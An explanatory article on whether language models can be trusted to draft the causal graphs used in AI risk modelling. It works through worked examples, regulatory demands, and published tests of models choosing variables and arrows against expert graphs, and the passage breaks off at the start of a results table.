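# Can language models be trusted to build the causal models used in AI risk analysis?

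## What a causal model is, and why AI risk analysis needs one

A causal model describes which things cause which others. Epidemiologists use causal models to decide whether an exposure causes a disease, and engineers use them to trace how a reactor could fail. More recently, researchers have begun to build them to estimate how an AI system might contribute to a cyberattack, a biological weapon or some other serious harm. The worst of these harms have not happened, so analysts cannot estimate their likelihood from past frequencies. Instead, they have to set out the steps that would lead to the harm and judge each one separately. This work needs specialists, who are scarce, so analysts have started to give parts of it to large language models, the text-generating systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. Whether they can trust the results depends a good deal on which part of the causal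 model they delegate.

### A graph with four variables

Analysts usually draw a causal model as a causal graph, a diagram in which each variable is a node and each arrow runs from a cause to its direct effect. A graph in which no path of arrows returns to its starting point is a directed acyclic graph, or DAG. Here is a small one for an attack on a company by fraudulent email:

capability → break-in → harm ← defence

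*Capability* is whether the attacker has an AI model that writes convincing messages, and *break-in* is whether the attacker gets into the company's network. *Harm* is whether the attacker then steals or locks the company's data, and *defence* is how well the company watches for intruders already inside. Missing arrows are assumptions too. Leaving out an arrow from *capability* straight to *harm* means assuming that the AI model helps the attacker get in but doesn't help afterwards, which a security specialist might well dispute.

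A Bayesian network is a DAG with a probability table on each node. As Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, explain, a root node (one with no arrow into it) needs a probability for each of its possible states. Every other node needs probabilities that depend on the states of its parents, the nodes whose arrows point to it. Leave defence aside for a moment and suppose, with invented figures, that the attacker has the capable AI model in 30% of attempts. With it the attacker breaks in 40% of the time, and without it 10%. Half of all break-ins end in harm, and harm never occurs without a break-in. Then:

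P(break-in) = 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.19

P(harm) = 0.19 × 0.5 = 0.095

So 9.5% of attempts cause harm. The chance is 20% when the attacker has the capable AI model and 5% when the attacker doesn't. An investigator can also use these probabilities to reason from effect to cause. After learning that an attempt caused harm, the investigator should raise the probability that the attacker had the AI model from 30% to 0.3 × 0.2 / 0.095, or about 63%.

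### What an arrow claims

That arithmetic did not require the arrows to be causal, and a table of correlations would have given the same answers. A causal arrow also means that changing the first variable would change the second. Joffe, Gambhir and colleagues (2012), in *Causal diagrams in systems epidemiology*, illustrate the difference with three graphs of the variables X, Y and Z. In the first, X causes Z, which causes Y. The second reverses that chain, and in the third Z causes both X and Y. These graphs have quite different causal meanings but imply the same statistical pattern, in which X and Y are unrelated once Z is known. Of the ways to link X and Y through Z, only the graph in which both cause Z implies a different pattern. Choosing among the first three requires knowledge of how the world works.

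The choice matters once anyone acts on the graph. Suppose, as an extreme case, that skilled crews make 30% of the attempts, always use the capable AI model, and would break in 40% of the time with or without it, and that nobody else has it. Every figure in the calculation above stays the same, but skill is now a confounder, a common cause of having the AI model and of breaking in. An analyst who relies on the original graph will predict that taking the AI model away from attackers would cut the rate of harm from 9.5% to 5%, when in fact it would change nothing. The usual remedy is adjustment, which means comparing attempts at the same level of the confounder, such as skilled crews with and without the AI model, and averaging the results across levels. In the extreme case every skilled crew has the AI model, so the data cannot show what effect it has on them.

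Adjusting for the wrong variable also introduces error. Break-in is a mediator, a variable on the path from cause to effect. Half of break-ins end in harm whichever AI model the attacker had. An analyst who adjusts for break-in will therefore wrongly conclude that capability has no effect on harm, because the adjustment removes the only path by which capability acts.

Harm is a collider, a variable with two causes in the graph. Suppose that half of the companies have strong defence and half weak, and that a break-in leads to harm 20% of the time at companies with strong defence and 80% at those with weak defence. Defence has no influence on who gets in. If an analyst studies only the attempts that ended harmlessly, as in a file of near misses, attackers broke in about 16% of the time at the well-defended companies and about 4% at the others. Strong defence then appears to make break-ins more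 likely, because a break-in at a poorly defended company usually causes harm and is therefore left out of the file.

These rules depend on the direction of the arrows. If access to the AI model makes a crew skilled, the arrow between skill and capability reverses. Skill is then a mediator instead of a confounder, and the analyst should not adjust for it. One wrong arrow in a drafted graph is therefore enough for the analyst to get the adjustment wrong.

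### Fault trees and event trees

Safety engineers used diagrams of this kind, called fault trees and event trees, before Bayesian networks existed. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces their first large-scale use to the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. A fault tree starts from an unwanted event, such as damage to a reactor core, and works backwards through the combinations of failures that could produce it. An AND gate marks failures that must all occur, and an OR gate marks failures where any one is enough. An event tree starts from an initiating event and branches forward, with a probability at each fork.

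Both fit inside a Bayesian network, because a gate is a simple kind of probability table. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) combines them this way. When every step in a path must succeed, it multiplies the steps' probabilities, so steps of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5 give the path a probability of 0.1. If a second, independent path has a probability of 0.05, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9 × 0.95, or 0.145. For simplicity, the paper leaves out the "leak" term for unmodelled paths, so any path the drafter fails to think of gets a probability of zero.

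The network is worth its extra complexity when steps share a cause. For example, attacker skill may raise the odds of success at every stage, and the modeller can add it as a common parent. But a DAG cannot represent a feedback loop, such as attackers and defenders adapting to each other. The probability tables also grow quickly with the number of parents. A node with ten two-state parents needs 1,024 rows.

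### The two kinds of AI risk model

A risk model is a causal model of how a hazard leads to harm, with or without probabilities. Two designs lead the field.

Murray and colleagues, most of them at the non-profit SaferAI, model an attack from beginning to end. They first list the possible combinations of attacker, target and method. For cyberattacks there are 560, which they narrow to a representative few. For each remaining scenario, they multiply the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that the whole chain of steps succeeds, and the damage if it does. They first estimate these quantities for a world without AI help, then ask how each would change if attackers had an AI model able to solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty. Finally, they run simulations to turn the estimates into a range for yearly damage.

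The hard judgment comes earlier, when the modeller decides how many steps to divide the chain into. Finer steps show more of the mechanism and are each easier to estimate, but they commit the modeller to particular routes and leave out others that an expert would have implicitly allowed for. Murray and colleagues keep dividing the steps until an expert could estimate each one numerically, and stop where the choice of steps would add more error than it removes.

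The other design starts from a decision. AI companies publish safety frameworks with thresholds at which they promise extra precautions. In *Toward Risk Thresholds*, Jackson and colleagues find that most of these thresholds are yes-or-no tests that depend on words such as "meaningful" or "significant". They propose a Bayesian network in which the threshold is a node with states from low to intolerable, influenced by AI capabilities, attackers' behaviour and defences. Such a network could show which capability would bring the threshold closest if it advanced unexpectedly. The white paper is a proposal with a case study on phishing, so the argument for this design rests mainly on its record in other fields where data are also scarce, such as ecology and shipping.

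In the workshop paper's comparison, the scenario model gives operational detail about particular attacks, while the threshold network gives a wider view of how the variables depend on one another. Jackson and colleagues found no consensus at the workshop on which structure suits which risk. They also identify a weakness in most current risk models, which assume that parameters are independent. An AI model that is good at writing malware, for example, is probably good at hiding it too. But even ten parameters have forty-five pairwise correlations, and few modellers try to estimate them.

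### Who asks for risk models

The European Union makes the most explicit demand. Its AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to assess and mitigate systemic risks. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary Code of Practice, describes one way to comply. Signatories commit to writing scenarios for each systemic risk (Measure 2.2) and using them to model the risk with "at least state-of-the-art risk modelling methods" (Measure 3.3). They must then estimate probability and severity (Measure 3.4), but can use a verbal grade such as "moderate". The Code does not define the state of the art, and the workshop experts found no agreement on what it is.

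The Code is voluntary, but it now has some force. According to the European Commission, most of the relevant providers have signed it, and for signatories the Commission focuses its enforcement on whether they keep to the Code. Its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. According to the law-firm bulletin WSGR Data Advisor (2026), the Commission can now obtain access to models, require corrective measures, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

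California's law is looser. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, and to publish summaries of their assessments. It does not mention risk modelling, and it is less strict than Jackson and colleagues suggest in the threshold paper, where they read it as requiring measurable thresholds that automatically trigger mitigation. But it does define catastrophic risk in causal terms, as a foreseeable risk that a model will "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It is hard to see how a developer could judge a material contribution without some account of how the model would lead to the harm.

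The developer chooses the form of that account. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes the law as leaving companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check the claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. California may go further. On 18 November 2026, the governor's office released recommendations for baseline standards set by the state and mandatory independent testing (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). These recommendations are not yet law.

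### Where language models come in

Regulators want more risk models than the available experts can easily build. Murray and colleagues get their numbers by expert elicitation, a structured way of collecting and combining specialists' judgments. They use a form of the Delphi process, in which experts make estimates alone, discuss one another's figures and then revise their own. A risk model often has tens of parameters. Experts estimate each parameter at about five levels of AI capability, giving a best guess, a low value, a high value and a degree of confidence for each level. With twenty parameters, each expert would provide 400 figures in each of two rounds. Murray and colleagues estimate that a single risk model takes up to a month of part-time work from people who know both AI and the field of the attack. Participants in the 2026 workshop also thought that useful estimates require both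 kinds of knowledge, and that very few people have both.

Because of this shortage, Murray and colleagues put the same questions to simulated experts, which are language models prompted to answer as specialists would. The models ranked benchmark tasks by difficulty and supplied probabilities, but only after the researchers had chosen the scenarios and broken them into steps, with human specialists to check them.

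An analyst could ask a language model to choose the variables, draw the arrows between them, or supply the numbers, and mistakes in these three jobs have different consequences. If the 40% in the phishing example is wrong, the analyst can vary it, see how much the answer changes, and correct it when better evidence arrives. If attacker skill is missing, or its arrow points the wrong way, new evidence will not fix the mistake, because Bayesian updating changes the probabilities in a graph but not its variables or arrows. Jackson and colleagues therefore treat building the structure as a separate step from filling in its values, and call for regular review of both.

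Human reviewers may also find numbers easier to check than steps. Murray and colleagues gave a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities to review, three of which they had falsified along with their rationales, and he objected to all three. They tested only one expert and did not change the steps, so the test doesn't show whether he would have noticed a missing step.

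## How experts draw causal graphs, and how two graphs are compared

To judge a graph drafted by a language model, researchers usually count how many arrows it shares with a reference graph, which is one made by human experts. How useful this count is depends on how the experts made their graph and on whether shared arrows are the right thing to count.

### Drawing a graph in a workshop

Experts have no standard procedure for drawing a causal graph together. *How to develop causal directed acyclic graphs for observational health research*, a 2024 scoping review, found little guidance on how to consult experts and named stakeholder workshops as one possible method. Its example is a workshop that *Reflection on modern methods* (Rodrigues, Kreif and colleagues, 2022) describes step by step.

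The researchers were studying online consultation in England's National Health Service (NHS), in which patients and health care professionals write to each other instead of meeting or phoning. They needed a graph to decide which confounders to adjust for. They invited six health care professionals, six researchers, three patients, three NHS commissioners and two people from industry. The 20 participants met online for two and a half hours, partly in three smaller groups. In each group a facilitator drew the graph while the others talked, because people who had never used causal graphs found it hard to draw one.

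The groups began by brainstorming. They agreed on what the intervention was, listed the outcomes they expected from it, and then listed the factors that influence who uses it. In the second phase, refinement, each group concentrated on one outcome, such as the use of hospital services. Rodrigues and colleagues had planned to start this phase from a saturated graph, which has an arrow between every pair of variables, and to ask participants which arrows they would remove. This makes experts decide on every missing arrow. When experts start from a blank page, nobody can tell later whether they rejected an arrow or forgot it. But the half-hour was too short. The participants spent it naming confounders, and the research team filled in the remaining arrows afterwards.

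For the third phase, the team drew its own graph from published studies, following a method from *Evidence synthesis for constructing directed acyclic graphs (ESC-DAGs)* (Ferguson, McCann and colleagues, 2020). The method is to redraw each study's conclusion as a small graph, assess whether each arrow is causal, and merge the arrows into one diagram. The team meant to discuss this graph at the workshop but ran out of time, so it emailed the graphs to the participants, few of whom replied.

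In the last phase, the research team reconciled the two graphs alone. Seven confounders appeared in both, including the patient's age, income and health literacy. The team's graph had six more, such as the patient's reason for making contact. The participants had added two that the team had not, the patient's digital literacy and level of English. The final graph kept all fifteen.

Rodrigues and colleagues therefore settled the disagreement by including all fifteen variables. This is fairly safe if the variables really are confounders, but if one were a mediator or a collider, adjusting for it would introduce an error. They also suggest keeping several graphs when experts cannot agree, and checking whether the results change from one to another.

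### The COVID-19 and Alzheimer's graphs

*Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues, 2025) tests language models on recent expert graphs, which the models are less likely to have memorised. Two of these graphs describe COVID-19 and one describes Alzheimer's disease. The experts who drew them handled disagreement in quite different ways.

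The COVID-19 graphs come from Mascaro, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Modeling COVID-19 disease processes by remote elicitation of causal Bayesian networks*. They began in early 2020, when no large set of patient data was public. They started each graph with a two-hour online workshop for 7 to 12 medical specialists. In total, 35 experts spent 126 hours in workshops and individual meetings. The modellers brought a starting template based on the literature, so that the experts had something to criticise. They then usually asked for the direct causes and direct effects of one variable at a time. When an expert placed a new variable between two others, the modellers asked whether the arrow directly linking those two was still needed. If two variables influenced each other, the modellers avoided a loop by drawing only the arrow for the influence that came first, acted fastest or was strongest.

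After the workshops, the modellers checked the drafts in individual meetings. Eleven of these meetings reviewed a workshop's graph, and ten of those included an expert who had not helped draw it. In the form that Srivastava and colleagues use, the graph of the respiratory infection has 11 variables and 20 arrows, and that of later complications has 63 and 138.

Mascaro and colleagues report strong consensus among the experts, except about the immune system. The team set its immune model aside, partly because the subject was so contentious, and did not publish it with the others. The published graphs may therefore make the experts look more united than they were. The experts had also seen the same template and heard one another's views, so their agreement was not independent. Many of them had little experience of treating COVID-19, because Australia had few cases at the time.

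Some subjects give experts less to argue about. *Urinary tract infections in children* used moderated discussion and describes a full Delphi process as unnecessary, because many of the causes and effects were visible events in a clear order.

Abdulaal, Hadjivasiliou and colleagues (2024) consulted five specialists in neurology or neuroradiology for the Alzheimer's graph in *Causal Modelling Agents*. The specialists' individual graphs differed substantially, according to Srivastava and colleagues. An arrow stayed in the combined graph if at least two specialists agreed on it, so an arrow can count as correct even if the other three left it out. The result has 11 variables and 19 arrows. If the threshold had been three specialists, the graph might have been sparser, and a language model could have received a different score for the same answers. It is also hard to judge a model's score on this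 graph without knowing how each specialist would score.

Experts can agree on a causal graph and still be wrong. None of the five experts drew an arrow from biological sex to the build-up of tau, a protein involved in Alzheimer's disease. Abdulaal and colleagues' system, which combines a language model with patient data, proposed that arrow. They cite laboratory work from 2022 which found that females have higher levels of a protein that increases the build-up. The evidence is still emerging, but anyone scoring a draft against the experts' graph would have to count the arrow as a mistake, and would also give a language model credit for repeating any error the experts share.

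### How much two clinicians differ

If experts disagree, a model can reasonably differ from any one of them. *InsightFlow* (Gupta, Adhikary and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model differs from clinicians more than they differ from each other. The study used transcripts of 46 first therapy sessions, averaging about 1,800 words. For each transcript, two clinicians independently drew a graph of what had made the patient vulnerable, what had set off the patient's problems and what kept those problems going. The clinicians started from the current problems and worked backwards, adding an arrow only if the transcript supported it.

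The language model was Llama-3 8B, a small open model from 2024. Gupta and colleagues first prompted it to list the factors in the transcript. They then went through pairs of factors and asked the model whether the first caused the second.

To compare the graphs they used NetSimile, a score from 0 to 1 for how similar two graphs are in shape, for instance in how many arrows meet at each node. They report a similarity of 0.38 to 0.46 between the model's graphs and the clinicians', against 0.37 to 0.53 between two clinicians, and conclude that the model falls within the normal range of human variation. The sessions were in two groups of 23, however, and the groups gave different results:

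| Sessions | Clinician A and clinician B | Model and clinician A | Model and clinician B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Group 2 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.40 |

In the first group, the model was closer to each clinician than the clinicians were to each other. In the second, where the clinicians agreed more, the model was further from both of them. Its lowest figure, 0.36, is slightly below the reported range. The model therefore matched the level of agreement between clinicians only in the group where that level was lower.

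NetSimile doesn't account for what the nodes represent, so two graphs of the same shape about unrelated patients would get a perfect score. Gupta and colleagues therefore also measured how similar the nodes' wording was in meaning. Across all the sessions, the model's factors scored 0.73 to 0.76 against the clinicians', compared with 0.81 between the two clinicians. The model seems to have found mostly the same factors as the clinicians, though it sometimes listed one twice, as with "increased stress" and "stress increasing".

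The model's graphs were also denser. They contained 29% of all possible arrows (27% according to the abstract), compared with about 25% for the clinicians. They averaged 1.06 triangles each, compared with 0.40 and 0.14 for the two clinicians. Where a clinician drew a chain A → B → C, the model often added a direct arrow from A to C. The reviewers generally found these extra arrows plausible, but that is weak evidence that they belong in the graph. Asking about one pair at a time makes it easy to add them by mistake, because if A causes C only through B, the right answer to "does A cause C?" is yes, even though a direct arrow from A to C would be wrong.

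Clinical reviewers who did not know where the graphs came from rated the model's graphs about 3.2 to 3.4 out of 5 on average. These averages mean little because the reviewers hardly agreed with one another. Their Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, ranged from −0.02 to 0.07.

People can agree much better on a narrower task. For *iTAG* (2026), eleven annotators read texts and judged, for each ordered pair of concepts, whether the first caused the second. Their agreement was 0.79 on Krippendorff's alpha, which has a similar scale. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the *iTAG* figure concerns the presence of arrows and the *InsightFlow* figure concerns the quality of whole graphs. The *iTAG* annotators also all judged the same pairs, whereas the clinicians in *InsightFlow* had to choose the variables as well.

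Both studies are about extracting a causal graph from a text, so *InsightFlow* is better evidence that a language model can summarise someone's causal account than that it can produce its own. A graph extracted from a text is also easier to check than one drawn from general knowledge. A reviewer can look up the passage that supports each arrow, but an analyst modelling an attack that has never happened has no transcript to check the draft against.

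### Counting arrows

Most studies score a draft by its precision and recall. Precision is the share of drafted arrows that are in the reference graph, and recall is the share of reference arrows that the draft contains. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The phishing graph from the previous section, capability → break-in → harm ← defence, serves as the reference here. Suppose a draft omits the arrow from defence to harm and adds one from capability to harm. Two of the draft's three arrows are correct, so its precision is 0.67. It contains two of the three reference arrows, so its recall is also 0.67, as is its F1. The structural Hamming distance (SHD) is 2, because SHD counts the arrows that must be added, deleted or reversed to turn one graph into the other.

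An F1 score alone does not show which kind of mistake the drafter makes. On the COVID-19 respiratory graph, one language-model method in Srivastava and colleagues' tests had an F1 of 0.60, with a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.45. Nearly all of its arrows were in the reference graph, but it missed more than half of the experts' arrows. Low recall would be more worrying in a risk model, because a path missing from the graph gets a probability of zero.

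All these measures treat every arrow as equally important, but an analyst who wants to know what an intervention would do cannot assume that the arrows are.

### What one reversed arrow can do

Suppose that access to an AI model makes attackers more skilled, that skill makes their attacks more successful, and that the AI model also helps them directly. This is the pattern X → M → Y with an additional arrow from X to Y. Let access and skill each have a variance of 1, and let the relationships, with invented strengths, be:

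skill = 0.8 × access + noise

success = 0.5 × skill + 0.2 × access + noise

The total effect of access on success is the effect through skill plus the direct effect, 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.6.

Suppose the drafter reverses the first arrow, perhaps reasonably thinking that skilled attackers are more likely to get hold of good AI models. Skill then looks like a confounder, so the analyst compares attackers of equal skill and reports an effect of 0.2, a third of the true effect. A policymaker relying on that figure would greatly underestimate what restricting access could achieve. The analyst could not detect the mistake from the data, because both graphs have an arrow between every pair of variables and so neither implies any independence that could be tested.

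The two graphs differ by one arrow, so the SHD is only 1. A draft that left out the direct arrow from access to success would also have an SHD of 1, but its user would still find the correct total of 0.6, because no adjustment is needed under that draft.

Peters and Bühlmann (2013), in *Structural Intervention Distance (SID) for Evaluating Causal Graphs*, proposed a measure that separates these cases. They consider every ordered pair of variables and ask what would happen if an analyst estimated the effect of the first on the second by adjusting for the first variable's parents in the drafted graph. If the second variable is itself one of those parents, the analyst takes the effect to be zero. The SID is the number of pairs for which this method can give a wrong answer when the reference graph is true. For the draft with the reversed arrow, the six answers are:

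| Effect | True value | Value from the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Access on skill | 0.8 | 0 |
| Access on success | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Skill on access | 0 | 0.8 |
| Skill on success | 0.5 | 0.66 |
| Success on access | 0 | 0 |
| Success on skill | 0 | 0 |

Four of the six are wrong, so the SID is 4. The figure of 0.66 is too high because an analyst using the draft has no reason to adjust for access, so part of the direct effect of access (0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16) is added to the effect of skill.

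Peters and Bühlmann prove that in a graph with p variables, one wrong arrow can make up to 2(p − 1) of the p(p − 1) answers wrong. They also compare two drafts of a five-variable graph, each with an SHD of 1. The draft with an extra arrow has an SID of 0, while the one with a reversed arrow has an SID of 8 out of 20, the most that one wrong arrow can cause in a graph of this size.

An extra arrow doesn't increase the SID because it only makes the analyst adjust for a variable unnecessarily. The SID is zero whenever the draft contains every arrow in the reference graph, however many others it has. A drafter could therefore get an SID of zero by putting the variables in the right order and joining every pair. With limited data, though, each unnecessary adjustment can make the estimates less certain, and in a Bayesian network each extra arrow enlarges a probability table. It therefore makes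 sense to report the SID alongside a count of arrows.

The SID also does not measure the size of an error. Reporting 0.66 instead of 0.5 counts the same as reporting 0 instead of 0.8. It is not a true distance either, as *Model-oriented Graph Distances via Partially Ordered Sets* (2025) points out, because swapping the draft and the reference can change the result. Anyone comparing two experts' graphs must therefore first decide which expert to treat as right.

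It can be difficult to decide which way an arrow should point. In *Causal Models with Tiny Data*, a study of dementia care in rural and Indigenous communities, Singh, Mathur and colleagues compared a graph agreed by experts with graphs from Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2. The three models' graphs had six arrows in common. The experts drew five of these but reversed the sixth, which ran from the patient's life-space (how far and how often the patient gets about) to the burden on the caregiver. Relieving caregivers could help patients get out more if the experts are right, but would make no difference if the models are. Singh and colleagues had data on only 20 patients, too few to settle the matter, and they suggest that the influence may run both ways over time.

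## Choosing the variables

Someone has to decide which variables a causal graph contains before experts can disagree about the direction of its arrows. To estimate an effect, an analyst has to include every important confounder without mistaking a mediator or a collider for one.

*Metabolic syndrome and liver fibrosis in nondiabetic MASLD*, a study of liver scarring, shows how researchers choose variables by hand. They started from an expert graph and adjusted for six variables (age, sex, race or ethnicity, smoking, alcohol and statin use). They left out eleven other measured variables, including body mass index, blood pressure and blood glucose, because they were potential mediators. Someone who only wanted to predict scarring would probably have kept them. *Causal Machine Learning Is Not a Panacea* (2026) warns that machine-learning practitioners are tempted to adjust for every variable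 they have measured. It recommends checking each variable against the causal graph and keeping only those measured before treatment.

### The Coronary Drug Project test

*Do LLMs Act as Repositories of Causal Knowledge?* (Huntington-Klein and Murray, 2024) tested whether language models can sort variables in this way. It used the Coronary Drug Project, a 1965–1985 trial of drugs for men who had had a heart attack. In the placebo group, death rates differed by 13.1 percentage points between men who took their pills as instructed and men who did not. A placebo should have little effect on survival, so most of that gap must come from confounding; sicker men, for example, may find it harder to keep taking pills. In 1980 the trial's researchers adjusted for the variables they thought relevant, which reduced the gap only to 9.4 points. Later analyses reduced it to 2.5 by using better confounders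 and statistical methods. This gives the experts' later choices some outside support, which is rare for a reference list of confounders.

The test had 172 candidate variables. The confounders came from three expert lists, published in 1980, 2016 and 2024. Murray helped compile the 2016 and 2024 lists. The 2024 experts added variables such as depression and education, and removed 19 from the 1980 list because they found no evidence of a link. Another 60 candidates, such as blood type and hair loss, were in the trial's data but not on any of the lists.

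Huntington-Klein and Murray tested three 2024 models, GPT-4o, o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with two kinds of prompt. In the direct prompt, they described patients prescribed "medication X", some of whom did not take it, and asked whether a given variable confounded the effect of taking X on mortality. In the indirect prompt, they asked separately whether the variable affected taking X and whether it affected mortality, and counted it as a confounder if both answers were yes. They ran each prompt ten times on GPT-4o and Claude and once on o1-preview.

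With direct prompts, the models accepted most of the 1980 list but did much worse on the later lists. They accepted only 53 to 63% of the variables that the 2024 experts had added, and were more likely to accept the ones those experts had removed. Only GPT-4o accepted as many as half of the variables added in 2016.

The models' answers on the 2016 additions are defensible. These variables were all follow-up measurements of things that the 1980 list included only as measured at the start of the trial, such as whether a man was taking diuretics. The prompt mentioned only one decision about whether to take the pills, and anything measured after a patient has begun to take or skip them may be a consequence of that decision, and so a mediator. The experts presumably included the follow-up measurements because the men kept deciding whether to take their pills, and a symptom one year can affect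 that decision the next.

### How much a "yes" is worth

Indirect prompts made the models accept far more. Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted 80 to 86% of the variables that experts had chosen, depending on the list, but also 65 to 74% of those they had rejected. The likelihood ratio shows how much an analyst learns from such an answer. It is the rate at which the model accepts true confounders divided by the rate at which it accepts other variables:

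lowest: 0.80 / 0.74 = 1.08

highest: 0.86 / 0.65 = 1.32

Suppose an analyst starts out thinking that a variable has a 50% chance of being a confounder. Based on the likelihood ratios, a "yes" from Claude raises that probability to only 52 to 57%. A "no" is more informative and lowers it to between 29 and 43%, but an analyst who dropped every variable that Claude rejected would lose 14 to 20% of the experts' confounders.

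The paper also reports that the same model and prompt accepted 89.5% of all the variables on average. This is hard to reconcile with the two ranges, because it is above both. The ranges may count only the variables that Claude accepted in all ten runs. By either measure, Claude accepted most of the variables that the experts had rejected.

But the test was somewhat unfair to the models. The prompts did not mention that the patients had had heart attacks or that X was a placebo, both of which the experts knew. About 25 of the 60 supposed non-confounders were expected side effects or by-products of the trial's active drugs. A real drug, unlike a placebo, might cause an ulcer, which could both make a patient stop taking the drug and shorten his life. Some of the other non-confounders are closely related to variables on the experts' lists. "Cigarettes per day" counts as a non-confounder and "cigarette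 smoking" as a confounder, and the same goes for "insulin use" and "diabetes". The paper rejects the first of each pair because the trial recorded it for only some of the men, which a model could not have known.

The indirect prompt also offered no correct answer when a variable was a consequence of taking the pills, such as the return of unused medication. The closest option was that the two were statistically related but neither caused the other, and the researchers counted that answer as a link. For all these reasons, the true likelihood ratio is probably higher than 1.1 to 1.3, though it is hard to guess by how much.

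Huntington-Klein and Murray concede that where a model and the experts differ, they cannot prove the experts are right. The model could be reasoning better, but they think this is unlikely, mainly because each model's own answers were so often inconsistent.

### Repeated runs and reworded prompts

The next table shows the share of variables whose answers stayed the same or changed. The last two rows compare two versions of the direct prompt that differed only in the order of the multiple-choice options.

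| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer in all ten runs, direct prompt | 65.1% | 63.4% |
| Same answer in all ten runs, indirect prompt | 75.6% | 40.1% |
| Different result after reordering the options | 36.7% | 65.7% |
| Switch between never and always a confounder | 4.6% | 16.3% |

The third row overstates the effect of the order. Huntington-Klein and Murray sorted the variables into those that a model never, sometimes or always accepted, so a variable that went from ten acceptances to nine counts as different, and some changes like that would happen by chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the last row, which counts only variables that went from one unanimous answer to the opposite one. For GPT-4o, this happened to about one variable in six.

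Earlier work found that a model's answers can depend on how the question is worded. Long, Schuster and Piché (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Build Causal Graphs?*, asked GPT-3 about the arrows in four small medical graphs. Adding the words "According to medical doctors" raised its accuracy from 0.33 to 0.83 on a graph about alcohol, but lowered it from 0.67 to 0.33 on a graph about diabetes.

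Zhang, Heckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Employing General-Purpose and Biomedical Large Language Models with Advanced Prompt Engineering*, asked GPT-4o to design 46 drug studies, including the choice of variables to adjust for. They found no significant difference between two prompting strategies (p = 0.93), but this doesn't show that prompting has no effect on the choice of variables. They had picked both strategies after a trial of seven, and they compared average scores over nine design questions. An average can stay the same even if the model gives different answers about the particular variables an analyst needs.

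An analyst can detect this kind of instability without an expert by running the prompt several times and shuffling the options. But consistent answers can still be wrong. Claude was more consistent with the indirect prompt than with the direct one, partly because it accepted nearly everything.

### Statins and the missing variable

Someone has to list the variables before a model can sort them. Aziz and Brookhart (2025), in *Can Contemporary Large Language Models Provide the Domain Knowledge Needed*, asked language models for a complete causal graph without giving them any candidate variables. The prompts described a hypothetical study of whether statins, which lower cholesterol, prevent cardiovascular disease in adults. The researchers ran four styles of prompt on GPT-4o and one on o1, three times each, which produced 15 graphs.

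The researchers judged completeness against the seven items in a standard American risk score: age, gender, race, cholesterol, blood pressure, diabetes and smoking. None of the 15 graphs included race. Seven had all six other items, though the abstract says "more than half", and the other eight had five. Cholesterol was missing from six graphs, including all three from o1. The best results came from asking GPT-4o to work step by step, which produced three graphs that lacked only race.

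Cholesterol is a strange variable to leave out of a graph about statins, but it is awkward to include. It is a confounder, because doctors prescribe statins for high cholesterol, and a mediator, because statins work by lowering it. One of GPT-4o's graphs had arrows in both directions between statins and cholesterol, so it was not acyclic. Aziz and Brookhart point out that the solution is to use separate nodes for different times. Choosing variables therefore includes deciding when to measure them, which was also the difficulty with the follow-up variables in the Coronary Drug Project.

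The references were unreliable too. With a prompt that included a worked example, GPT-4o cited 31 sources over three runs, and six of them did not exist. Two of o1's three runs also included an invented source. Other references were real but had the wrong name, year, title or link, so a reviewer would have to look up every one.

Whether omitting race is a serious mistake depends on the standard used to judge it. A risk score is a list of predictors, and a predictor is a confounder only if it also influences who gets the treatment. Predictors and confounders overlap more than usual here because American doctors use the score to decide who should take a statin. *Prognostic value of PREVENT, PCE, and social determinants of health* explains that the older equations differ by sex and race. To the extent that doctors followed them, race affected who took statins, and a study of those patients should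 account for it.

The American Heart Association has since published new equations, called PREVENT, that do not use race, though an extended version includes a measure of deprivation in the patient's area. The 2026 US guideline replaces the older equations with PREVENT, according to Khan and Eaton in *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians*. Some scores elsewhere still use ethnicity. *Race and Ethnicity in Cardiovascular Disease Risk Prediction for Multiethnic Populations* cites Europe's SCORE2, which has multipliers for different ethnic groups, and Singapore's score, which includes ethnicity as a variable.

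If race were removed from the list, seven of the 15 graphs would include every remaining variable. Race would not be safe to omit even then. The designers of PREVENT wanted to take race out of clinical algorithms, but doctors may still have prescribed statins unequally to patients of different races. All three expert lists for the Coronary Drug Project include race. Some of the statin graphs include income or socioeconomic status, which might account for part of race's influence.

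Scoring graphs against only seven variables also fails to detect when any other variable is missing. For instance, frailty could affect both whether a doctor prescribes a statin and how long the patient lives, but a graph would lose no marks for leaving it out. A graph would also lose no marks for including unnecessary variables, so the study is evidence only about omission.

### Tests on later models

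Nobody seems to have published a rerun of either test on a 2026 model, although Huntington-Klein and Murray designed theirs for others to repeat. The nearest substitute is in *SurroPilot*, where Li and Wei (2026) built a tool for analysing clinical trials. They gave language models a description of an HIV trial with 24 clinical variables, and compared the variables the models chose over 100 runs with the ten that experts had chosen for adjustment.

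| Model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
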